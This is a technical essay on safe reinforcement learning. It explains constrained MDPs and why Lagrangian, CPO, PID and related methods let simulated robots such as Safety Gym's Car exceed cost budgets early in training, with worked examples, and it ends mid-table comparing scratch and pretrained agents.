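# Safety Violations Early in Safe Reinforcement Learning, and Simulation Pretraining as a Remedy

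## Constrained reinforcement learning and safety during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. Such programs have beaten the best human players at Go and learned to control complex robots. Most of that success came in simulators, where a bad move does no harm. On a physical machine, trial and error can break the machine or injure someone.

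Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise the expected score in problems where it matters to perform reasonably, or to respect safety constraints, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" covers safety during learning and safety in deployment, and a system can have one without the other. For example, a robot that drives carefully after training may have crashed hundreds of times during it.

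### A robot, a goal and hazard zones

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated environments for measuring how well agents respect safety limits while they train. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes one of its robots, Car, which has two wheels with separate motors and a third that rolls freely. Car has to reach a goal, a circle on the floor that moves somewhere else each time the robot arrives. Other circles are hazards. The robot can drive through them, and that may well be the quickest route. The layout changes at random before every run so that the robot can't memorise a path. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on newer software and kept this robot, the task and the hazards.

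The *agent* is the learning program that controls the robot. The *state* is the robot's position and speed, and the locations of the goal and hazards, at one moment. The agent observes the state through sensors such as an accelerometer and a simulated lidar. An *action* is a command to the two motors. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In current work it is usually a neural network whose weights change during training. The *reward* is the score for each step; Car earns some for moving towards the goal and more for reaching it. An *episode* is one run, here 1,000 steps long, after which the environment resets.

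The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, called the return. Researchers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know the transition probabilities at the outset and has to learn about them by acting.

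A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost function c and a budget d. In the robot's case the cost is 1 for every step inside a hazard and 0 for every other step. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the objective in its usual discounted form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\dots\big]\le d$$

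Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and cost of taking action a_t in state s_t at step t, and the expectation E averages over the randomness in the starting state, the environment's response and the policy's actions. A policy that satisfies the inequality is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A *violation* occurs when a policy's expected cost exceeds d, though some authors use the word for a single entry into a forbidden state.

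Ray and colleagues used an undiscounted version in their experiments. They summed the cost over the 1,000 steps of an episode and set d = 25, so the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in hazards on average. The time in hazards that a given d allows depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a robot that spends a steady 2.5% of its steps in hazards has an expected discounted cost of about 2.5, so a discounted limit of 25 would let it spend a quarter of its time there.

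A simpler design would subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out in advance which penalty produces the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe agent, and too large a one may yield an agent that learns nothing. They add that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent within the limit during training, even when the final policy is safe. With a CMDP, the designer specifies the acceptable level of safety directly and leaves the trade-off between reward and safety to the algorithm. Many algorithms still use a penalty internally, but they adjust its weight, the Lagrange multiplier, during training.

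Reward and cost conflict in these environments. Ray and colleagues added an adjustable penalty to PPO, a widely used algorithm, and tested it on the 18 Safety Gym tasks with hazards or other unsafe elements. The penalty cut PPO's final return to 24% of unconstrained PPO's, and its excess cost over the budget to under 3% of the unconstrained level. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, call policies that earn more reward than the best feasible one "tempting". Without such policies, ordinary reward maximisation would solve the constrained problem.

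Critics object that a CMDP only moves the problem of correct specification from the reward to the cost function, where an omission also produces an unsafe agent. Ray and colleagues accept that the cost function can be wrong, but reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements as readily as rewards, and that a cost such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward does. Their experiments did not test the conjecture about transfer.

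### An average limit and a limit on every state

The budget in a CMDP applies to the average cost over episodes. Suppose the robot avoids every hazard in three episodes out of four and spends 100 steps inside a hazard in the fourth. Its average cost is (0 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 25, which equals the budget, so the policy is feasible. A policy that avoids every hazard in 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside one is also feasible, because 1,000 / 40 = 25.

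Limiting the average cost is sensible for motor wear or energy use, but it is a poor way to limit collisions. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass rests on a stable surface. One wrong release breaks the glass, however many earlier releases were correct. For such cases they define a *state-wise* CMDP, in which the cost of every transition must stay at or below a threshold w. If w is 0 in the hazard example, the robot may never enter a hazard.

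There are several intermediate positions. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways of writing the limit. Four of them look like this for the robot, without discounting:

| Kind of limit | Condition | Consequence for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Average cost per episode ≤ 25 | Single episodes may cost far more than 25 |
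| Total cost, almost surely | Cost ≤ 25 with probability 1 | No episode costs more than 25 |
| Joint chance constraint | Probability of entering any hazard during an episode ≤ 1% | At most one episode in a hundred includes an entry, on average |
| Cost per step, almost surely | Cost = 0 at every step with probability 1 | The robot never enters a hazard |

The average limit remains the most popular, largely because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so an algorithm that can estimate one can estimate the other. The joint chance constraint is much harder to optimise directly, and Wachi and colleagues report that most work replaces it with an approximation. The usual approximation relies on the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 therefore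 guarantees that at least 99% of episodes are free of unsafe steps, but a budget of 25 gives no information about the probability, which cannot exceed 1 anyway.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, builds this guarantee into the cost. Let δ be the acceptable probability of ever being unsafe in an episode that visits T + 1 states. Each unsafe state has cost 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state has cost −δ/(T + 1), so an episode with N unsafe states has total cost N − δ. Requiring the expected total to be at most 0 therefore requires the expected number of unsafe states to be at most δ, and by the inequality above, the probability of any unsafe state is also at most δ. The argument is exact without discounting, but with discounting the probability can exceed δ by an amount that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

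This constraint is conservative and can rule out policies that rarely enter a hazard. For example, suppose δ = 0.01 and a policy enters a hazard in only one episode out of 200, but stays there for 100 steps when it does. The probability of entry is 0.5%, which is within the limit, but the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5, fifty times the limit, so the constraint rules the policy out.

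### A safe policy and a safe training process

All of these limits apply to a single policy, but training produces a long series of policies. Ray and colleagues trained Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and updated its policy after every 30,000 steps, which produced about 333 successive policies.

Xu and colleagues call the aim of making the finished policy feasible *safe deployment*. If training goes through policies π₁ to π_K, safe deployment requires only J_c(π_K) ≤ d. *Safe exploration* requires J_c(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K. For the robot, that means all 333 policies, including the early ones, when the network has learned almost nothing about hazards or even steering.

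This distinction is separate from the one between average and per-state limits. An agent could keep to an average budget of 25 throughout training and still drive through hazards regularly. Another could enter hazards many thousands of times during training and end up with a policy that never touches one. Papers describe both as safe, so a reader has to check which limit a paper uses and which policies it applies to.

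As Wendl and colleagues put it, an agent can perform poorly while it learns, but it has to remain safe in every episode. Safety violations hardly matter in a simulator, since a reset undoes any damage. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) explain in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* why real systems are different. A real system has no separate training environment, so the agent explores on equipment that someone needs to keep running. There is often only one copy of that equipment, and it may be fragile, expensive or slow, with an hour to several months between decisions. An algorithm that must repeat a mistake many times before correcting it is poorly suited to such a system, however good its final policy.

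A familiar way to prevent dangerous behaviour is to hard-code safeguards. For example, a helicopter's software can override the learning agent and climb whenever the aircraft gets too close to the ground. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) say this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent running a power grid.

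### Where the agent's experience comes from

Another option is to let the agent make its mistakes where they do no harm. This *source environment* can be a laboratory or a *simulator*, a program that computes how a system would respond to each action. The *target environment* is the real system, where violations do cause harm. The two environments never match perfectly, and the difference in how they respond to the same action is called the sim-to-real gap. Some systems have no good simulator. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give data-centre cooling plants and the handling of deformable objects as examples too complex to model properly.

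A *critic* is a learned function that predicts the future reward or cost of a state, or of an action in that state. It lets the agent judge an action without waiting for the episode to end. A *replay buffer* stores past transitions, each recording a state, an action, the result and the next state, so the agent can learn from them repeatedly.

*On-policy* algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from data produced by older policies, another controller or a human operator. This difference directly affects safety because, as Ray and colleagues point out, a standard agent without a replay buffer or a model of its environment has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Old logs can only partly replace this experience, because a well-run system seldom violates its limits and its logs therefore contain few unsafe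 events.

### How safe exploration became a research problem

Concern about risk in reinforcement learning is older than the CMDP benchmarks. In the 1990s, Matthias Heger proposed judging a policy by its worst outcome instead of its average. García and Fernández reproduce an example in which, leaving aside a term common to both, one policy earns 311 on average and another 310. The first can earn as little as 44, while the second always earns 310, so the second is better under Heger's rule. When Chris Gaskett tested a learning algorithm based on this rule in 2003, the agent was extremely pessimistic. Alexander Hans and colleagues used "safe exploration" in the title of a 2008 conference paper.

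García and Fernández surveyed this scattered work in 2015 and divided it into methods that change what the agent optimises, which include constrained methods, and methods that change how it explores. They observed that most exploration rules ignore risk. A common one picks a random action some fraction of the time, and that action is as likely to be a disastrous one as a harmless one. They also describe an early case of giving the agent a head start, in which the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began with several neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. They credit this with speeding up learning and, indirectly, reducing damage.

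A year later, Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in their list of five practical research problems in AI safety. They gave the example of an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They considered safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems and outlined several approaches, including expert demonstrations, free exploration within a region known to be safe, and oversight by a trusted policy. They also suggested that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world. But they thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations.

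## Why constrained agents exceed their limits early in training

A budget influences an agent only through training, so the first policy does not reflect it. Because the policy network starts with random weights, the motor commands of Safety Gym's Car robot are at first unrelated to where the hazards are. The robot enters some hazards by accident, and the number depends on the layout.

Starting with a random policy is not always unsafe, because a robot that can't walk may never reach anything dangerous. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a four-legged robot called Ant for running in a wide circle, but limited how much time it could spend outside a narrower safe zone. When trained with an ordinary adjustable penalty, Ant stayed roughly within this limit until about the 350th policy update, when it learned to run and its time outside the zone spiked.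 The dangerous period can therefore come at the start of training or when the robot first becomes able to reach danger.

### Learning the cost by incurring it

Car's designers know that hazards are unsafe, but the agent receives only sensor readings and has no evidence that a particular reading is bad until it drives into a hazard. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, conclude that a *model-free* agent, which learns without a model of how its environment responds, will almost certainly visit unsafe regions while learning a safe policy. Only some form of prior knowledge can make this less likely.

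The cost also gives no warning. It is 0 just outside a hazard and 1 just inside, so driving towards a hazard feels the same to the agent as driving away from it. The cost critic has to supply the missing foresight. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) gives a common form of its target:

$$Q_C(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma_C\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{a'}Q_C(s',a')\right]$$

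The critic's value for an action is the immediate cost plus the discounted value of the next state. An untrained critic has random weights, so its values are meaningless. Training first corrects the value of the action that enters the hazard, then the value of the action before that, and so on. This is slow when costs are rare. If one stored transition in 1,000 is unsafe and each update uses 256 transitions, about 77% of updates contain no unsafe transition.

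Early in training, the minimum in the formula also makes the critic's target lower than the cost that the current policy will incur. The target is calculated as if the agent will take the safest available action at every later step, which a nearly random policy does not do.

Training the policy against the critic can make the error worse. Suppose three actions all have a true future cost of 10, and the critic estimates them at 7, 10 and 13. A policy that minimises estimated cost picks the first because the critic has underestimated it. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this bias accumulates because the low estimate becomes part of the target for earlier states. In its experiments, a standard off-policy agent severely underestimated its cost and satisfied the constraint poorly. The paper proposes replacing the estimate with an upper confidence bound,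 a value high enough that the true cost probably lies below it. Critics can also overestimate cost, and Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, note that the difficulty of estimating future cost can make policies either too aggressive or too conservative.

### Exploration noise

A policy that avoids hazards on average can still hit them, because the agent adds randomness to its actions to discover better ones. Achiam and colleagues used Gaussian policies, in which a network outputs the mean command and separate learned parameters set the spread. Suppose Car's mean command would take it past a hazard with 10 cm to spare, and the noise shifts its path sideways with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Car then hits the hazard on about 16% of passes. If the standard deviation later shrinks to 4 cm, Car hits it on about 0.6%. Early in training, the spread is usually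 wide and the average path is also poor.

### Lagrangian training

Most constrained agents learn to respect the budget through a Lagrange multiplier λ, which converts the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". Training repeats four steps:

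1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Average their costs to estimate J_c.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is its learning rate.
4. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

The penalised PPO that Ray and colleagues tested is the best-known version, *PPO-Lagrangian*. PPO works with *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. PPO-Lagrangian replaces the reward advantage A_r with A_r − λA_c, where A_c is the corresponding advantage for cost. *SAC-Lagrangian* builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. In the usual notation, its policy maximises

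$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\lambda\,Q_C(s,a)\right]$$

where Q is the reward critic. The middle term is a bonus for randomness, which keeps the agent exploring and adds to the risk from noise. SAC-Lagrangian also depends directly on the cost critic, so it inherits the critic's early errors.

An invented example shows how long the multiplier can take to work. Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, the untrained policy incurs a cost of 100 per episode, η = 0.02, and λ starts at 0. Each batch then raises λ by 0.02 × (100 − 25) = 1.5. If the reward for driving through hazards is large enough that the policy turns cautious only when λ reaches 6, the agent needs four updates, each with a batch of episodes from the unsafe policy. At ten episodes per batch, it runs 40 episodes at 75 units over budget, for a total excess cost of 3,000 units, before its behaviour changes.

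The trouble continues after that, as in this possible continuation:

| Batch | Cost per episode | λ after the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 40 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 25 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.9 |

Batches 5 and 6 add another 500 units of excess. The multiplier λ keeps rising while the cost is above 25, even though the cost is already falling, so λ peaks just as the cost reaches the budget. The policy then becomes needlessly cautious. Because cost can't be negative, λ can fall by at most 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 per batch, a third as fast as it rose. When λ drops below 6, the policy becomes reckless again and the cycle can restart.

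Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as a familiar problem from control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past errors, which engineers call *integral control*, and badly tuned integral controllers overshoot and oscillate. For a simplified continuous-time problem with policy parameters x, an objective f to minimise and a constraint g(x) = 0, they reproduce a 1988 result by John Platt and Alan Barr:

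$$\ddot{x}+A\dot{x}+\alpha\,g(x)\nabla g(x)=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g$$

This is the equation of a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters back towards the constraint. The multiplier's learning rate α sets how strong this pull is, and the matrix A determines how quickly the oscillations die out.

Lagrangian methods have proofs of convergence to a feasible optimum, but this guarantee applies only to the final policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the proofs rely on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which allows many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. The problem persists in current work. *SGPC* (2026) reports severe oscillations in reward and cost, especially when the policy approaches the boundary of the safe set.

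Raising η would reduce the initial excess. In the example, η = 0.04 would halve it to 1,500. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01 in their experiments and got better results with 0.01, but they warn that too high a rate makes the algorithm overcorrect and behave too conservatively.

Another response is to start with a large λ. Achiam and colleagues set it to 1,000 for a simple point robot, which kept the robot within its limit but could substantially reduce its return. They doubt that a large initial λ is enough in general. After λ has fallen, the agent can learn a new skill that requires a higher λ before the update can raise it enough, as happened when Ant learned to run.

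### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues proposed *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit, including those in the middle of training. CPO doesn't carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. At each update it looks for the best nearby policy whose predicted cost is within the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\left[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\le d,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

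The states in both expectations come from the current policy π_k, and the actions from the candidate π. The left side of the first constraint predicts the candidate's cost without running it. The prediction is reliable only if the two policies behave similarly, so the second constraint restricts the search to a *trust region*, where the average Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most δ. This divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

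Solving the exact problem takes too much computation for a large network, so CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the weights and the divergence as a quadratic one. It solves this simpler problem, computing a new multiplier in the process, and then shortens the step if the sampled data show that it would break a constraint.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the budget. In that case CPO takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and only reduces cost:

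$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{T}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

Here θ is the vector of network weights, b is the gradient of the cost and H describes how the divergence grows as the weights change. The step goes to the edge of the trust region before any shortening.

The well-known guarantee is a bound on the cost after an ordinary update:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

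Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage measured against the old policy. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, so the second term is √0.02 × 0.995 × ε / 0.005², or about 5,630ε. Their budgets in the circle tasks were 5 and 10. Even with ε = 0.1, the bound allows a cost 563 above the budget. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200, so the bound rules out nothing. With a budget of 10, it rules out any possible cost only when ε is below about 0.034.

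Shrinking the trust region tightens the bound, but the region would have to be very small. With ε fixed at 0.1, limiting the excess to 1 would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, more than 300,000 times smaller than the value in the experiments. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because ε also shrinks when the policies are more alike. Still, Achiam and colleagues accept that the fully guaranteed version of their update would take steps too small to be practical.

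CPO did much better in experiments than the bound suggests. "Constrained Policy Optimization" tested it on a point robot, Ant and a simple humanoid learning to run in a circle, and on the point robot and Ant learning to collect apples while avoiding bombs. In every experiment, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust region often overcorrected or undercorrected. In most of these tasks, the cost also included a learned prediction of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, which made it less sparse. This almost completely compensated for CPO's approximation errors, but the predictor had to learn from experience.

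None of this protects an agent that starts well above its budget. The bound applies only when the update problem has a solution, and Achiam and colleagues can guarantee a solution for their theoretical update only if the first policy is feasible. An agent that starts with an infeasible policy has to take recovery steps, and the bound does not limit how many. If one trust-region step can reduce the robot's cost by at most 10, and the robot again has a budget of 25 and an initial cost of 100, successive batches are over budget by 75, 65, 55 and so on down to 5. At ten episodes per batch, the excess cost totals 3,200 units, slightly more than the 3,000 that the Lagrangian agent accumulated before it became cautious. Real batches can be much larger. For Ant's circle task, each policy ran for 100,000 steps, or 200 full-length episodes, before the next update.

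CPO's record on harder tasks is weaker. Stooke and colleagues cite Ray and colleagues' finding that simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed CPO on Safety Gym. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) states that CPO often fails to satisfy its constraints in practice. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam, CPO's lead author, recounts that Safety Gym revealed CPO's limits and prompted a change of direction that led back to the Lagrange multiplier.

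### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues kept Lagrangian training but replaced the multiplier's update with a *PID controller*, a standard device in engineering that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Δ is the current excess J_c − d, I is the running sum of past excesses, kept from going below zero, and ∂ is the increase in cost since an earlier batch, or zero if the cost has fallen. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D weight Δ, I and ∂ respectively. With K_P = K_D = 0, the controller reduces to the ordinary method.

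The proportional term responds to the current excess at once and disappears when the excess does. In the worked example, keeping K_I = 0.02 and adding K_P = 0.05 gives λ = 3.75 + 1.5 = 5.25 after the first batch and 3.75 + 3 = 6.75 after the second. The policy turns cautious after two batches instead of four, which halves the initial excess to 1,500. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still below the budget. But the controller can only respond to costs the agent has already incurred, so no choice of constants prevents the excess in the first batch.

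On Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues started every agent with random weights and found overshoot or oscillation in most environments under the ordinary method. They scored each run by its total excess cost over all policies. Adding proportional control improved this score in all four environments they examined in detail, for every K_I below about 0.1, with four runs per setting. Raising K_I to 0.1 without proportional control also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot in the examples they show.

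Later tests have been less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In the task where Car drives to a goal, the mean cost during training was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with the ordinary method and 16.8 with CPO. But the worst episodes had higher costs under PID control, with a 99th percentile of 83 compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

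The constants also need tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), lowering K_D from 1 to 0.001 in a task where Car pushes a box raised the violation rate from 51% to 99.8% and the average cost from 35 to 121. When Car had to press buttons instead, the violation rate was at least 99.8% at every K_D tested. *LOCU* (2026) found that in a task with several constraints, only a narrow range of constants kept the costs reasonably stable near their limits. Finding good values would require running the agent repeatedly, which would itself cause violations on a real system.

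*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another way to change how the multiplier λ responds to cost. Under the ordinary objective, the best λ for a fixed policy is zero when the cost is under budget and the maximum when it is over. The new method avoids that jump and met its mean-cost budgets in all six settings tested, although a mean under budget can still include high costs early in training.

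### A budget that starts strict

Sootla and colleagues kept the learning algorithm unchanged and varied the budget. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets tended to have smaller spikes in cost at the start of training, so their method, *Simmer*, starts with a budget well below the real one and gradually raises it.

Simmer also adds the remaining budget to the state. Without discounting, this number starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. Sootla and colleagues give the example of a robot that can take either of two safe routes through a hazard zone. The routes cross, and switching routes at the crossing would exceed the budget. The robot can't determine which route it has taken from its position alone, but it can from the remaining budget. The agent can also use the remaining budget to track how close it is to a violation throughout the episode.

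In tests on a simulated pendulum that must swing upright, two automatic schedulers greatly reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, apart from an initial burst. One is a controller with proportional and integral terms that raises the budget when costs are low and lowers it when they are high. The other uses Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, to choose whether to lower, keep or raise the budget after each round of training.

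The Safety Gym experiments combined PID control with a simple schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Over five runs per task, this combination generally gave a lower cost rate during training than PID control alone, with similar returns. It needed more experience because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies instead of one.

The worked example suggests why a stricter starting budget doesn't remove the burst. With a starting budget of 10, λ rises by 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 per batch instead of 1.5, but it still takes four batches to pass 6, so the excess over the real budget of 25 is still 3,000. The strict budget helps more later, when an overshoot from 10 to 20 stays within the real budget. Sootla and colleagues call an initial burst "inevitable" for their model-free approach and see no way to remove it without further assumptions about the environment.

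### Penalties before the limit is reached

An ordinary multiplier that starts at zero stays there until the first violation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, apply a penalty earlier. Their method, PCPO, subtracts the following function of g = J_c − d from the objective:

$$\varphi_\tau(g)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g\le -\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\\[2mm] \tau g-\dfrac{1}{\tau}\log\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}+\dfrac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

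The slope of this function acts as the multiplier. With τ = 10, the slope is 0.01 when the cost is 10 units under budget, 0.1 at one unit under, and 1 at a tenth of a unit under. From a hundredth of a unit under budget onwards, it stays at 10. Older barrier methods used only the logarithm, which is undefined once the cost exceeds the budget. Stooke and colleagues had pointed out that such methods typically need to start from a feasible policy, which may be a problem for agents with random weights. PCPO's straight-line extension removes that requirement, but above the limit it amounts to a fixed penalty with weight τ, which the designer again has to choose in advance.

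PCPO also adds a small reward near the boundary for actions that strongly affect the constraint, to direct exploration there. Yang and colleagues compared it with six other methods on four simulated robots that had to move forward under a speed limit. The table shows the average cost and return they reported over six runs for PCPO, an older barrier method called IPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a trust-region algorithm.

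| Robot and cost limit | IPO: cost / return | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost / return | PCPO: cost / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 247 / 1,096 | 259 / 1,307 | 239 / 1,342 |
| Walker, 333 | 344 / 3,138 | 295 / 2,785 | 313 / 3,572 |
| Ant, 465 | 505 / 3,966 | 467 / 3,444 | 449 / 3,752 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 476 / 3,835 | 515 / 3,303 | 432 / 3,747 |

PCPO was the only one of these three to stay within every limit. Its costs also varied much less than TRPO-Lagrangian's, with a 95% confidence interval of ±16 on HalfCheetah, against ±294. But these averages do not separate the first episodes from the rest. The tasks are also a weak test of safety early in training, since a robot that hasn't learned to run is unlikely to break a speed limit.

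Yang and colleagues also state a theoretical result that, for any initial policy, PCPO accumulates less violation than Lagrangian methods, and the gap grows without limit as training continues. If cumulative violation can't be negative, the Lagrangian agent's total must also grow without limit, so the result can't apply to a Lagrangian agent that eventually stays within its budget. It also can't give PCPO an advantage in the first batch of episodes, which both agents run with the same untrained policy.

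### When early penalties make the agent timid

Stronger and earlier penalties can stop an agent from learning its task, because it can satisfy almost any safety limit by doing nothing. When Achiam and colleagues trained Ant with a fixed penalty of weight 1, it incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

Shperberg and colleagues built a small grid world in which constrained algorithms fail to learn a safe route to the goal. The agent has to cross at least five squares of cold river and may spend at most five steps in the water, so walking straight across is both safe and optimal. Agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both ended up staying on the starting square. A partial crossing counts against the limit and earns no reward, and the agents never found the full crossing.

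The agent may also fail to recover from its early experience. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a tendency to overfit the first experiences, which damages later learning. In one experiment, training an agent too heavily on its very first interactions damaged the rest of its learning beyond recovery. In another, an affected agent had collected data good enough to learn from but could no longer use them.

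*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) applies this idea to constrained agents. Heavy penalties at the start discourage exploration, so the agent gathers data from only a small part of its environment and remains overly cautious. With CPO, the effect grew stronger as the cost limit tightened. Resetting the agent is a common remedy for primacy bias, but it can be catastrophic on a safety-critical system. The paper instead proposes learned representations of how safe each state is.

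Shperberg and colleagues started with loose limits and tightened them during training, the opposite of Simmer's schedule. They tested this on Safety Gym's Car with densely packed hazards, using the last 5% of each run as the deployment phase. A version that tightened the limit only after the agent had reached a stable policy raised returns by 40% to 900% over PPO-Lagrangian and by 15% to 80% over CPO. The policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian and the schedule met the final limit, but those trained with CPO did not, with or without the schedule.

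Agents can also learn bad habits under loose limits. In a second grid world, the agent could spend only one step in the river and had to walk around it. Agents on a fixed loosening schedule kept a route that broke the final limit, while agents with the strict limit from the start found the safe one. The version that waited for a stable policy solved both grids. All of these schedules increased the cost during training, so Shperberg and colleagues recommend them only with an accurate simulator or during some other period when violations do no harm.

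## Counting violations during training

The same training run can look safe on one measure and dangerous on another. In an invented example, two agents learn the same hazard task. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, with a budget of 8 unsafe steps, and each agent updates its policy after every episode. One agent starts from random weights (from scratch) and the other from a policy pretrained in a simulator.

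| Episode | Scratch: unsafe steps | Scratch: longest unbroken unsafe stretch | Pretrained: unsafe steps | Pretrained: longest unbroken unsafe stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 30 | 106 | 96 |
| 2 | 210 | 21 | 60 | 57 |
| 3 | 90 | 15 | 40 | 36 |
| 4 | 35 | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The scratch agent clips many hazards briefly, while the pretrained agent enters few hazards but gets stuck in them. Six common measures split evenly over which agent is safer:

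| Measure | Scratch | Pretrained | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-policy cost | 5 | 7 | Scratch |
| Cost rate over all training | 0.085 | 0.030 | Pretrained |
| Largest cost in any iteration | 400 | 106 | Pretrained |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.022 | 0.063 | Scratch |
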